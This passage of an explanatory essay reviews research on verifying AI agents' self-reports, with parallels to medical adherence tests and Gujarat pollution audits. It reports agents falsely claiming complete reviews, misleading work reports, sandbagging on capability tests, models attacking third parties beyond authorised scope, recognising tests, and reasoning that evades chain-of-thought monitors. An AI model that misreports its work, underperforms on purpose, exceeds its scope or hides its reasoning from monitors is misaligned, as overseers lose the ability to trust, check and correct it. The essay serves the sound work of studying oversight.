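| Check the security of an infrastructure configuration | 100 | 1 |
| Decide whether a payments service is ready for release | 221 | 4 |
| Check mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 |
| Plan a software team's next round of work | 519 | 3 |

None of the tasks involved broken tools, missing files or pressure to lie. Each collection also fitted in the context window of all eight proprietary models, so those agents could have reviewed everything.

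Smyth and colleagues ran twelve models 20 times on each task, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, which left 1,140 runs. They counted a file as opened if the output of a tool the agent used included at least one line of text found only in that file. Seeing just the file's name did not count. Lines read by a subagent, a helper to which the agent had delegated part of the work, also counted.

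Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs, or 67.9%. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then sorted the reports from those runs by what they disclosed:

| Outcome | Runs | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% |
| Missed files and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% |
| Missed files and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% |
| Missed files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% |

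In 80.4% of the incomplete runs, the agent either claimed the work was complete or did not disclose the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of report misleading. The share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

Some reports were false. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read them all in full. This is an *overclaim*, a statement that the agent did work that its execution record shows it did not do. Other reports were misleading but contained no false statements. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully reported that it had "enumerated and compiled" all 221 modules of the payments service, but it had never opened 85 of them, and compiling a module doesn't show the agent its contents.

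These rates may overstate how often agents mislead users on ordinary tasks. Smyth and colleagues chose large collections with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which could bias comparisons between models. But agents that recognised the test may have reported more honestly than usual. When Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the incomplete runs, it gave the same verdict all eight times for 91.1% of them, though this doesn't prove that its verdicts were right.

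### What a claim of completeness is worth

At most about 47% of the agents' claims to have reviewed every file were true. 409 such claims were false, and 366 agents touched every file. If all 366 also claimed a complete review, then 366 of the 775 claims were true. If some of them made no such claim, the share of true claims was lower.

A report that doesn't mention skipped files is even weaker evidence that there were none. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed completeness in only eight of 100 runs, but in another 54 it skipped files without saying so. It opened every file in 18 runs. A user who assumed that Grok had opened every file unless it admitted otherwise would have been right in at most 18 of 80 cases.

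A second experiment shows that claims can become more reliable without agents becoming more candid. Smyth and colleagues ran six of the models another 1,200 times, either requiring or prohibiting the use of subagents.

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that touched every file | 258 of 600 | 405 of 600 |
| Incomplete runs with a misleading report | 81% | 94% |
| Largest possible share of completeness claims that were true | 55% | 81% |

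When agents used subagents, more of them finished the review, so more claims of completeness were true. But the agents that did not finish were less likely to report it. Self-reports in the Partners PrEP trial are similarly limited as evidence of honesty, because they looked accurate mainly when people took the drug.

### Did the unopened files matter?

False claims of completeness matter because the agents that made them had often missed something important. These agents missed 58.2% of the planted defects in their tasks, compared with 42.0% for agents that skipped files without saying so and 32.4% for agents that touched every file.

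Most of these failures probably came from not reading the evidence. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when all the lines needed to identify them had appeared in the tool output, and only 1.8% otherwise. Even among runs that accessed every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines.

Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects (76.8%), partly because admissions were more common in the proof review, where defects were harder to find. The groups contain different mixes of tasks, so incomplete reading may not explain all of the difference between 58.2% and 32.4%. Still, a user who reads an admission knows that the review needs finishing, but may approve the work after reading a false claim of completeness.

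### Reports from real coding sessions

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from ordinary work. Each came from a different randomly chosen session in SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between developers and coding agents in public software projects. They called a claim unfaithful if the agent's earlier records contradicted it or if it went beyond what those records established. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and three or more in 57.

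The accuracy figures that Yang and colleagues publish for their detector imply that about 484 of the agents' 2,356 claims, or roughly a fifth, were unfaithful. This share is lower than 37% because most reports make several claims. The figures can't be generalized to all coding agents, because the developers had chosen to share their logs and the collection may leave out sessions that they abandoned.

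To find out what agents get wrong, Yang and colleagues analysed a separate set of 339 claims that agents had admitted were inaccurate or unsupported after users challenged them. Of these, 69.3% overstated success. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported that it was done, but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place. Another reported that a fix was running and healthy, but the health check was for an older version.

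The tests and the health check in these cases were real, but the agents mistook evidence of an act for evidence of the state that the user wanted. Someone who takes a negative pregnancy test as proof of contraception also confuses the two. The set probably underrepresents subtle errors because it contains only those that a user noticed and an agent admitted.

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses the model GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the records that preceded it. They tested it against the same model given a simple prompt to find unfaithful claims.

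| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for unfaithful claims | 87% | 60% |
| Specificity | 98% | 96% |
| Flags that were right | 91% | 79% |

The detector's flags would be less reliable where agents misreport less often. If only 2% of claims were unfaithful, about 44% of its flags would be correct. The detector's measured accuracy also depends on the researchers' own annotations, which may share some of its mistakes. In one case, an agent reported that a software installation had created a file. The annotators accepted this as the normal result of a successful installation, but FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent hadn't checked that the file existed.

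### Are agents' admissions reliable?

In about 20% of the incomplete runs in OverclaimBench, agents admitted that their work was incomplete. OverclaimBench didn't check whether agents that touched every file ever wrongly reported a gap, so it can't show how often an admission is right.

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build or improve other AI agents, then compared 61 final reports with the coding agents' actions, the files they delivered and the feedback they received.

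| What the report asserted | Reports | Contradicted by the records |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | 40 | 9 |
| Partial completion or failure | 21 | 0 |

If the nine contradictions had fallen at random among the 61 reports, the chance that all nine would involve claims of completion would be under 2%. This calculation assumes the reports are independent, but the same five models wrote them. With only 21 admissions, the true share of false admissions could plausibly be as high as 13%. Still, the same pattern appears in patients, whose admissions are more credible because patients usually have little to gain by making them.

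Several of the false reports concerned checks that the agent had not run on the final version of its work. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its code-repair program produced the required output on both practice cases, but the model had never run the version it delivered.

Even if the models reported their own checks accurately in the other 31 claims of completion, what they built did not necessarily work. Wang and colleagues counted a report as contradicted only if it conflicted with records from the building stage, and ignored later failures on unseen tests. The agents that the models built from scratch scored an average of 11.2 out of 100 on those tests.

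### Training a model to confess

If agents misreport because success earns a reward, developers could try rewarding honest accounts of failure. OpenAI has tested such a method, which it calls "confessions".

The model first answers a question or carries out a task, and the developer scores the result as usual. The developer then asks for a second output, the confession, in which the model states whether it followed its instructions. A grader scores the confession only for honesty. If the model broke a rule and admits it, the admission earns a reward and doesn't lower the first score.

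Like the full amnesty discussed earlier, this method gives the model no new reason to avoid a violation, because a first answer that earned a high score by cheating keeps that score. The method also needs a grader that can recognise an honest confession. A grader that rewarded every admission would teach the model to confess to violations it hadn't committed, and one that missed well-hidden violations would reward the model for leaving them out of its confession.

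OpenAI reports that, averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those in which the model complied. The share of violations that went unconfessed is the 4.4% divided by the share of cases with a violation, so it depends heavily on how often the model misbehaved:

| Cases in which the model broke its instructions | Violations it did not confess |
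|---|---|
| 50% | 9% |
| 20% | 22% |
| 10% | 44% |

These rows are illustrations, but they show why 4.4% is not a miss rate. A developer who wants to use confessions to find violations needs to know how many violations the model leaves out of them.

Later results suggest that honesty training has not solved the problem for ordinary reports. After its model o3 made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI tried to reduce such claims by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. Smyth and colleagues note that the three GPT-5.6 models they tested came out after this work, yet gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. Those models might have done worse without such training. The result also isn't a test of confessions, because OverclaimBench assesses the ordinary report and includes no request for a separate account.

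### How training could produce false reports without intent

Training could lead an agent to claim falsely, without intending to deceive anyone, that it has read 240 files.

Developers train agents by rewarding outputs that a grader rates highly. If the grader can't see what the agent did, it may rate a confident claim of completeness above an honest account of what is missing, and training will then make such claims more common. Smyth and colleagues proposed this explanation but did not test it. It has some support from OpenAI, whose own diagnosis of o3 was that graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful.

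Overclaims could also develop even if the grader makes no mistakes. If every training task is short enough for the agent to finish, a report of completion is always true, and the agent may learn to end every task with one. This habit causes false reports only when the agent is given a task too long for it to finish. Showing the grader the execution record would not prevent this unless training also included tasks that agents sometimes fail to finish.

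Smyth and colleagues found that, within both the Claude and GPT families, the more capable models were about as likely as the others to present a partial review as complete. This result would be expected if the problem lies in what training rewards, but it doesn't rule out other causes.

Some false reports may occur because a model mistakes familiarity with the material for having checked it. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof, it sometimes restated the faulty step in its correct form, approved the proof, and reported that it had checked the argument line by line. The model may have reconstructed a familiar argument instead of examining the one in the file, much as a patient may assume she took this morning's tablet because she usually does.

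### Can a model describe what drives its behaviour?

A model may also misreport because it can't accurately describe how it makes its choices. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, studied this in a small artificial setting. They trained a language model, Qwen3-32B, to choose between products for 100 fictional characters. Each character had hidden preferences about five features, such as the price and noise of a washing machine, which the researchers set at random so that the model couldn't guess them from common sense. The training data showed only which product each character would choose.

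In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model how heavily it had weighted each feature, a question they had never trained it to answer. They then calculated how closely the model's choices matched the hidden preferences, and how closely its description matched its choices, with 1 meaning a perfect correlation and 0 meaning none.

| Stage of training | Choices and hidden preferences | Description and choices |
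|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Checkpoint 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At the earlier stage, the model used the preferences well but described them badly, although nothing in its training had rewarded it for hiding them. More practice at choosing made its descriptions accurate. Atkinson and colleagues removed parts of what the model had learned and found evidence that the preferences had moved to earlier layers of the network. They suggest that the preferences had to be in those layers before the model could use its existing ability to put information into words to describe them.

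A model might learn to describe its preferences separately from using them, so even an accurate description might not draw on the preferences that guide its choices. Atkinson and colleagues therefore measured whether the same parts of a model mattered for both choosing and describing. The 32 models with accurate descriptions averaged 0.34 on a similarity scale where 1 means an identical pattern, and the 32 with inaccurate descriptions averaged 0.08. The method can distinguish the two groups on average, but their scores overlapped, so it can't reliably show whether a single model's report is accurate. It has also been tried only on simple preferences that the researchers created.

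Poor introspective access explains false reports about reasons better than false reports about files. A model has to draw on something inside the network to describe its preferences, but it can check which files it opened by consulting the tool output in its context. An agent might still overlook part of a long record or repeat a subagent's summary without checking it, but these mistakes can't easily explain why an agent that had opened one proof claimed to have read 240.

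### What would show that an agent was lying?

Xiao and colleagues call a false report dishonest only if there is evidence that it conflicts with the model's own judgment when it made the claim. Suppose a model reports that every test passed, but the execution record shows that one failed. If the failure appears in the model's written reasoning just before the report, that supports a finding of dishonesty. Without that reasoning or similar evidence, the verdict on honesty is inconclusive.

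OverclaimBench leaves the question open because it compares reports with actions and does not infer what the agents believed. Xiao and colleagues' definition also covers only explicit claims, so the 213 reports that did not mention a gap would not count as dishonest, even if the agents knew about it.

A model's written reasoning is useful evidence but can be incomplete or misleading. Xiao and colleagues cite a case in which a model tried to upload data to an outside service although its reasoning described answering without any tools. They also warn developers against training a model directly on whether its reasoning reveals dishonesty, because the model may learn to obscure its reasoning instead.

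If a model admits when asked that it skipped some files, it probably had access to that information when it wrote its first report. But the question may have prompted it to recheck the record, so the admission doesn't prove that it knew at the time.

An experiment on incentives could provide better evidence, as the bogus pipeline did with people. Researchers could let agents finish a review, then warn a random half, before they write their reports, that someone will compare the report with the execution record. The warning would come too late to change which files they had opened. If the warned agents disclosed more gaps, at least some of the unwarned agents left out gaps they could have disclosed. That still wouldn't distinguish a plan to deceive from a trained habit of writing whatever is likely to score well. Falsifying the execution record, which is discussed in a later section, is stronger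 evidence of concealment, much like a patient throwing her pills away.

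## What outside evidence can confirm a safety measure that needs an AI system's cooperation?

Since agents' final reports are often wrong, a supervisor needs evidence that the agent did not write. What evidence is available depends on what the system was supposed to do. Five measures that developers use or have proposed depend on its cooperation:

| Measure | What the system must do | What it reports | Outside evidence | What stays unverified |
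|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated safety check or safety research | Do the work carefully and disclose problems | A verdict or a write-up | Execution records, planted errors, independent reruns | How well it looked for errors nobody planted |
| Authorised scope | Use only the systems and files it has permission to use | That it kept to the limits, or nothing | Access records, tests with tempting targets | Behaviour in situations nobody has tested |
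| Capability test | Try its best | Its answers | Further training, changed test conditions, internal measurements | Whether a low score means inability or lack of effort |
| Readable reasoning | Write down the reasoning behind its actions | The reasoning itself | Its actions, tests with known misbehaviour | Reasoning that never reaches the text |
| Disclosure under an agreement | Reveal its misconduct or misalignment | The disclosure | Records, reproduction of what it disclosed | Its goals, and anything it left out |

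A system's statements about its past work are self-reports, and a test score works like one too if the developer takes it to be the best the system can do.

### A security review of 40 files

Suppose a developer asks an agent to review 40 files for security flaws before a release. Beforehand, the developer plants eight flaws, each in a different file picked at random. The agent reports that it reviewed all 40 files and found six flaws, all of them planted. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

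The agent's claim to have reviewed every file is weak evidence by itself. Its six correct findings are better evidence, because it could hardly have described those flaws without reading the files that contained them.

The developer then checks a log that the agent could not edit. The agent received text from only 31 files, so its claim is false. The log shows that the agent received this text, but not that the agent examined it carefully. In OverclaimBench, agents missed about one defect in six even when they had seen every relevant line.

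The planted flaws measure how well the agent searched, and it found six of the eight. Of the two it missed, one was in a file it had opened and the other in a file it had skipped. The developer needs the log to tell these cases apart. Even without a log, there was a 90% chance that at least one of the eight flaws would be in the nine unopened files and go unreported.

The 75% is only a rough guide to how many real flaws the agent would find. Because the test used only eight planted flaws, the agent's true detection rate for flaws of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 97%. Suppose the developer initially thought there was a 20% chance that the files contained a real flaw. If the agent finds 75% of real flaws, its failure to report one lowers that chance to about 6%. If real flaws are harder to spot and it finds only 30% of them, the chance falls only to about 15%.

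Finally, the developer removes the planted flaws and gives the files to a second agent, built on a different model, without showing it the first report. This agent finds a real flaw in file 17, and a programmer confirms it. The developer now knows the release is unsafe, but can't tell from the rerun alone whether the first agent skipped file 17 or read it badly.

If the second agent had found nothing, the chance of a real flaw would have fallen from 6% to about 1.5%, assuming it also finds 75% of flaws and the two agents' errors are independent. But a copy of the first agent might miss exactly the same flaws, in which case the chance would have stayed close to 6%.

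Safety research is harder to check than a review like this. In an assessment of its newer models, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI warns that a model could alter evaluation results or mislead researchers about experiments. Work corrupted in this way may look ordinary and cause no immediate harm. OpenAI also found that both new models were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work than GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026.

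A developer can rerun an experiment that an agent reports. But a question that is still open has no known answer to check the agent's work against, and a rerun can't show which promising ideas the agent chose not to pursue. Mixing in projects whose results the developer already knows would partly solve this, and would serve the same purpose as planted flaws.

### Staying within an authorised scope

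Records are more useful for checking whether an agent kept to its authorised scope, because every command and network connection can leave an entry. Permissions can also make some violations impossible, whether or not the agent cooperates. But an agent often needs broad access to do its job, so developers also test what it does when it is able to exceed that scope.

Two such tests gave opposite impressions of the same models. According to Finance.ua's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI designed one of them after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July (the next section covers the inquiry). In that test, GPT-6 Astra never exceeded the authorised target, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without safeguards, did so in 48% of cases.

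The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models would attack third parties outside the scope of a simulated cybersecurity task. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. Astra looked like the safer model in OpenAI's test, so someone who saw only one of the two tests would judge the models differently depending on which one it was.

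Unclear instructions may explain part of the AISI result. When the researchers told Astra that anything not specifically listed was out of scope, the attacks fell substantially. But they also found that, in its reasoning, Astra had often recognised the limits before going ahead anyway. Neither test gives the rate of violations in ordinary use, which depends on how often an agent meets a similar temptation. Operators can still apply AISI's result by listing what is allowed and stating that everything else is forbidden.

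### When the system recognises the test

Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the system knows it is being tested. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* raises this objection to a prominent OpenAI test. OpenAI gave models difficult hacking problems and left a second, unauthorised answer in the surrounding test software. Astra never tried to take it, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol usually did. But in at least half the cases, Astra had reasoned about how it would be graded.

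A cautious developer should give less weight to Astra's result because Astra reasoned about grading. That reasoning doesn't prove that Astra spotted the trap, and it might have behaved just as well without suspecting anything. Suppose an agent commits no violations in 100 tests. If all 100 are informative, the developer can be 95% confident that the agent's true violation rate is below about 3%. If the agent recognised half of them as tests and would have behaved well in those regardless, only the other 50 are informative, and the limit rises to about 6%.

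Figures based on a model's written reasoning are also minimums, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. Mowshowitz describes Astra as already highly aware of evaluations, sometimes without saying so, and quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed even more signs of awareness.

The same problem affects evidence that safety training works. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how the company and Apollo Research trained two models to read and reason about rules against deception before acting. They then measured how often the models took covert actions, which meant deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for one model and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the other. OpenAI cautioned that the models may also have become better at recognising evaluations, which would make the improvement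 look larger than it was.

Testing a model without warning helps little if the model can recognise a test from its content, as Volkswagen's software could. Tests built from real tasks should be harder to recognise.

### Deliberate underperformance in capability tests

Developers test whether a model could do something dangerous, such as break into well-protected computer systems, and add safeguards if it scores highly. This works only if the model tries its best. A low score could mean that the model lacks the ability or that it is deliberately underperforming, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

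Clinicians face the same question with patients who may be exaggerating a memory problem. One method is to look for scores too low to be due to chance. A patient who remembers nothing should get about 50 of 100 two-choice questions right by guessing, and would get 35 or fewer only about 0.2% of the time. A patient who scores that low probably knew many of the answers and avoided them.

Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, looked for below-chance scores in three small language models, using questions with ten options, so that guessing would score 10%. Each model was told to underperform deliberately and then answered 500 questions in each of four subjects. None scored significantly below chance in any subject, and the lowest score was 15.6%. Two of the models largely ignored the instruction. The third complied, but mostly by favouring two options in the middle of the list, regardless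 of which answer was right.

The models had some ability to avoid right answers. When Cacioli told them to pick the option least likely to be correct, two of them scored 3% or lower in some subjects. A score far below chance is therefore a good reason to suspect sandbagging, but scoring above chance is not evidence that a model tried. The same is true of patients, since few people who fake a memory problem score below chance. Larger models might respond differently.

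Evaluators can also change what the model believes about the test. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes a method for exposing models that behave well only when they believe someone is overseeing them. To test for sandbagging, the researchers asked the same questions with and without a note saying that the questions stood in for dangerous capabilities and that a high score would count as a sign that the model could sabotage research.

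The model underperformed on 43% of the questions with the note and on none without it. The share rose to 96% after the researchers trained the model on invented documents that made the note believable. Before this training, the model had often doubted the note's description of the test and answered honestly.

This test works like the bogus pipeline. It can reveal underperformance that depends on the label, because an honest model should score about the same either way. It wouldn't detect a model that hides an ability under every condition. The 96% figure comes from one model, so it can't show how common sandbagging is.

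### Does further training raise the score?

Briefly training a model on a task may bring out an ability it is hiding. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) tested this on models trained to perform badly unless a prompt contained a password. For tasks with long answers, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, but one multiple-choice test required a few hundred examples.

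In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) then tested whether auditors could use such methods to identify sandbagging models. One team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities behind a password. The other three were honest, although two had distracting habits, such as switching languages. A second team had to identify the sandbaggers without knowing how the models had been trained.

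In the first phase, the auditors could read the models' answers, try different prompts and measure the models' internal activity, but could not train them. The auditors classified only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models, and the only model they recommended deploying was a sandbagger. One honest model was a weak model made to look larger, and its ordinary mistakes probably looked deliberate because the auditors expected more from a large model.

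In the second phase, the auditors could also train the models. For each test they tried, they trained the model on one correct demonstration and measured how much its score rose. They caught the sandbagger they had wanted to deploy and withdrew their suspicion of one honest model. But they became less sure that the other sandbagger, which they had caught before, was hiding its ability, so they classified only two of the five models correctly. They had run out of time to train that model on the one test where it was sandbagging. When the researchers did so later, its score rose by about 35 percentage points.

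Further training raised the scores of both sandbaggers, but it also raised those of some honest models, one of which gained 10 points on difficult science questions. The size of a gain may also not match how much ability a model was hiding. The sandbagger that gained about 35 points had been hiding only about 13, judging by its score with the password, so the demonstration must also have taught it something. At noughts and crosses, most models reached nearly 100% after training because the opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the moves in the demonstration.

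This ambiguity often doesn't matter for decisions about safeguards. If training brings out a dangerous ability, the developer knows the model is capable of it, whether the model had been hiding the ability or just needed practice. Training gives good evidence about what a model can do, but poor evidence about whether it had been trying its best. Taylor and colleagues accordingly recommend such training to remove any sandbagging, but warn that training is less reliable for detecting it.

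A low score after training still does not prove that a model is safe. Taylor and colleagues tested only ten models, including five in a practice round, and warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for reasons of their own. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that training also fails to recover withheld abilities from some models built to resist it.

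### Reasoning that people can read

Many AI systems write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they act or answer. A monitor, usually another model, can search this text for signs of misconduct. The chain of thought is another self-report, so monitoring it depends on the system writing down the reasoning that actually drives its actions.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, states that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra had more control over what it wrote and was less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors, Astra could underperform in tests without being detected and sometimes also succeeded in sabotage tasks.

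Financial Express gives figures for this control from more than 13,000 tasks. Where the reasoning ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words), models followed instructions to change how they reasoned at very different rates:

| Model | Instructions about its reasoning that it followed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

A model can control its reasoning without using that control to deceive. According to Inc. Russia, a later OpenAI study found that in some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past monitors. OpenAI stresses that its most worrying findings come from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, and that it found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text.

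Monitorability also fell in OpenAI's standard evaluations, according to the company's fuller safety report, which *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes. Part of OpenAI's reassurance may depend on this weakened monitoring. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But if the monitor relied partly on written reasoning, a model with less readable reasoning would receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better.

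Models are also doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. The OpenAI study attributes this to their growing ability, design and training, and to the wish to reduce computing costs. A smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a stronger one that writes little, and is easier to monitor, but it costs more to run. A developer can therefore pay more for reasoning that is easier to monitor, at least for tasks where a smaller model is good enough.

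Astra has drawn criticism for its "looped" processing, in which a model passes information through the same internal layers repeatedly before it writes the next word. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said it was "very valid" to worry that models could disable or completely evade monitors, according to *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026). The newer GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests, according to the assessment that Mowshowitz quotes.

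A model's chain of thought is still useful when it contains an admission. If the model writes that it is about to fake a test result, a supervisor has good reason to stop it. An innocent-looking chain of thought is now much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, just as a patient's claim of compliance is weaker evidence than an admission of noncompliance.

### Rewarding an AI system for disclosure

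All the methods so far try to find misconduct that a system hasn't revealed. Some researchers propose giving the system a reason to reveal it. A developer would promise a model a reward for evidence that it had sabotaged work, hidden an ability or pursued goals of its own. The reward might be money for a cause the model chooses, or computing time to use as it likes.

The proposal assumes that a model with such goals may be unlikely to achieve them by hiding, especially if a more capable model will soon replace it. Suppose success would be worth 100 to the model and it has a 1% chance of succeeding. Staying quiet is then worth 1. If the developer offers a reward worth 5 and the model thinks the developer is 50% likely to deliver it, the offer is worth 2.5, which is better than staying quiet. If the model thinks delivery is only 10% likely, the offer is worth 0.5 and the model does better to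 say nothing.

How well a developer can confirm a disclosure depends on what the model discloses. If the model admits that it altered a particular test, the developer can check the code and the log. If it admits to sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, it can demonstrate this by scoring higher. If it declares a hidden wish for power, the developer has nothing comparable to check, and a harmless model might declare the same thing to earn the reward for disclosing. Confirming a disclosure also doesn't show that the model revealed everything.

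A model's promise to behave well in the future is even harder to confirm. A developer would have to withhold payment until it could judge what the model had done, perhaps years later, and the model would have to trust the developer to pay.

The little evidence available suggests that offers can change a model's behaviour, but not that payment is the reason. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research group, and Kyle Fish, who leads work on model welfare at the AI company Anthropic. They let an older model, Claude 3 Opus, object to tasks it did not want to do, and in some versions offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. The model accepted the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers paid the $4,000. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than letting it take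 its objection to Fish. The experiment also did not test whether offers lead a model to disclose past misconduct.

One objection to such agreements is that AI systems may not want anything. Alexa Pan, who studies the idea at Redwood Research, replies that a model only needs to respond to incentives, whether or not it has an inner life. This seems right for a narrow exchange in which the developer can immediately confirm what the model discloses. It is less convincing for a long-term agreement, because it isn't clear that a promise made in one conversation would bind the same model in another.

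A more practical objection is that models have little reason to trust the offer. Developers routinely deceive them in tests, and an offer to reward a confession could easily be another test. Lukas Finnveden, Mia Taylor and Max Dalton propose that companies mark genuine offers with an "honest" tag and compensate models they have deceived in safety evaluations. The tag would work only if companies never misused it. It still seems better than giving up deception altogether, which would rule out many of the tests described above.

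Payment could also encourage the misconduct it is meant to reveal. Transformer points out that a model offered $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming might scheme, keep the proof and sell it. A developer could pay only for misconduct that happened before the offer, using its logs to confirm the dates. But later models may learn about the offer from their training data and expect another one. A full amnesty for future violations has the same problem. No experiment has yet shown how large a reward can be before it does more harm than good.

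A model may also lose more than it gains by disclosing. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, notes that a model that reveals its misalignment gives its developer a reason to modify it or keep it out of use. Unless the reward outweighs that loss, the models with the most to hide will be the least likely to accept the offer. A refusal would therefore be poor evidence that a model had nothing to disclose.

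### How far the comparison with medicine holds

In some ways, an AI system is easier to check than a patient. A researcher can give identical copies of a model the same questions with and without a label, and neither copy will remember the other's test, whereas a doctor can't have a patient repeat the same month with and without a warning that someone will test her blood. A developer can also run the same review 20 times to estimate how often an agent skips files, but only the log can establish what the agent did on a particular occasion.

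Researchers can also look for evidence inside the system. In the auditing game, Taylor and colleagues used *probes*, small programs that detect patterns of deception in a model's internal activity. One sandbagger had high probe scores across many tests, despite its innocent-looking answers. But probes also reacted to an honest model's habit of using double negatives, and the auditors didn't trust them enough to act on the correct signal. Internal measurements therefore need careful validation. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) argues that auditors could also intervene in these internal processes to bring out a hidden ability.

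Patients and AI models differ in the traces they retain. A tablet changes a patient's blood, so a laboratory can detect the drug days later even if nobody recorded the dose. Running an AI model doesn't normally change its parameters, the numbers set by training, so examining the model won't show which files an agent opened last week. Unless the agent changed something elsewhere, the only evidence is what someone recorded at the time, and it lasts only as long as someone keeps the record.

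If a clinic penalises patients for low tenofovir levels, some will take more tablets and others may try to cheat, but their kidneys will still clear the drug at the same rate. By contrast, a developer who penalises an indicator during training can change the relationship between the indicator and the behaviour. The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* describes an OpenAI study in which models often wrote openly that they planned to cheat on a task. When researchers penalised them for such thoughts, the models learned to leave them out of their reasoning and went on cheating, so their reasoning looked better but became worse evidence of whether they were cheating.

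A developer should therefore keep some indicators out of training and use them only for checking. Even then, a method for reading a model's reasoning may stop working with the next release, so developers need to validate it again each time. A clinic, by contrast, can rely on decade-old measurements of tenofovir's half-life, because it will be much the same in next year's patients.

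## Who should hold the records and do the checking?

A blood test or an execution record reduces reliance on the subject's word, but somebody still has to collect, store and report the evidence. If the subject chooses and pays that person, the evidence may be little better than a self-report. An experiment in India measured the effect of this arrangement.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chooses and pays its own auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures the pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sends the readings to the state regulator.

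Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly divided 473 plants into 240 that went on hiring their own auditors for two years and 233 that did not. For the second group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid the auditors a flat fee from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of these auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. In the second year, these auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat readings.

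Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants that had hired their own auditors. For particles in boiler smoke, those auditors had reported that 93% of readings were within the legal limit, but only 41% of the repeat readings were. The auditors' figures clustered just under the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good.

| | Plant hired the auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
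|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors wrongly reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

Some auditors probably skipped some readings. Plants that hired their own auditor paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees.

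Some audit firms were assigned to some plants and hired by others at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant it was assigned to than at one that had hired it, so the difference was not simply due to assigned auditors being more honest.

### Did honest readings reduce pollution?

About six months after the last audit visits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at plants in both groups. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at the plants with assigned auditors, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. But the share of readings within the limit was only 2.7 percentage points higher at those plants, a difference that could be due to chance.

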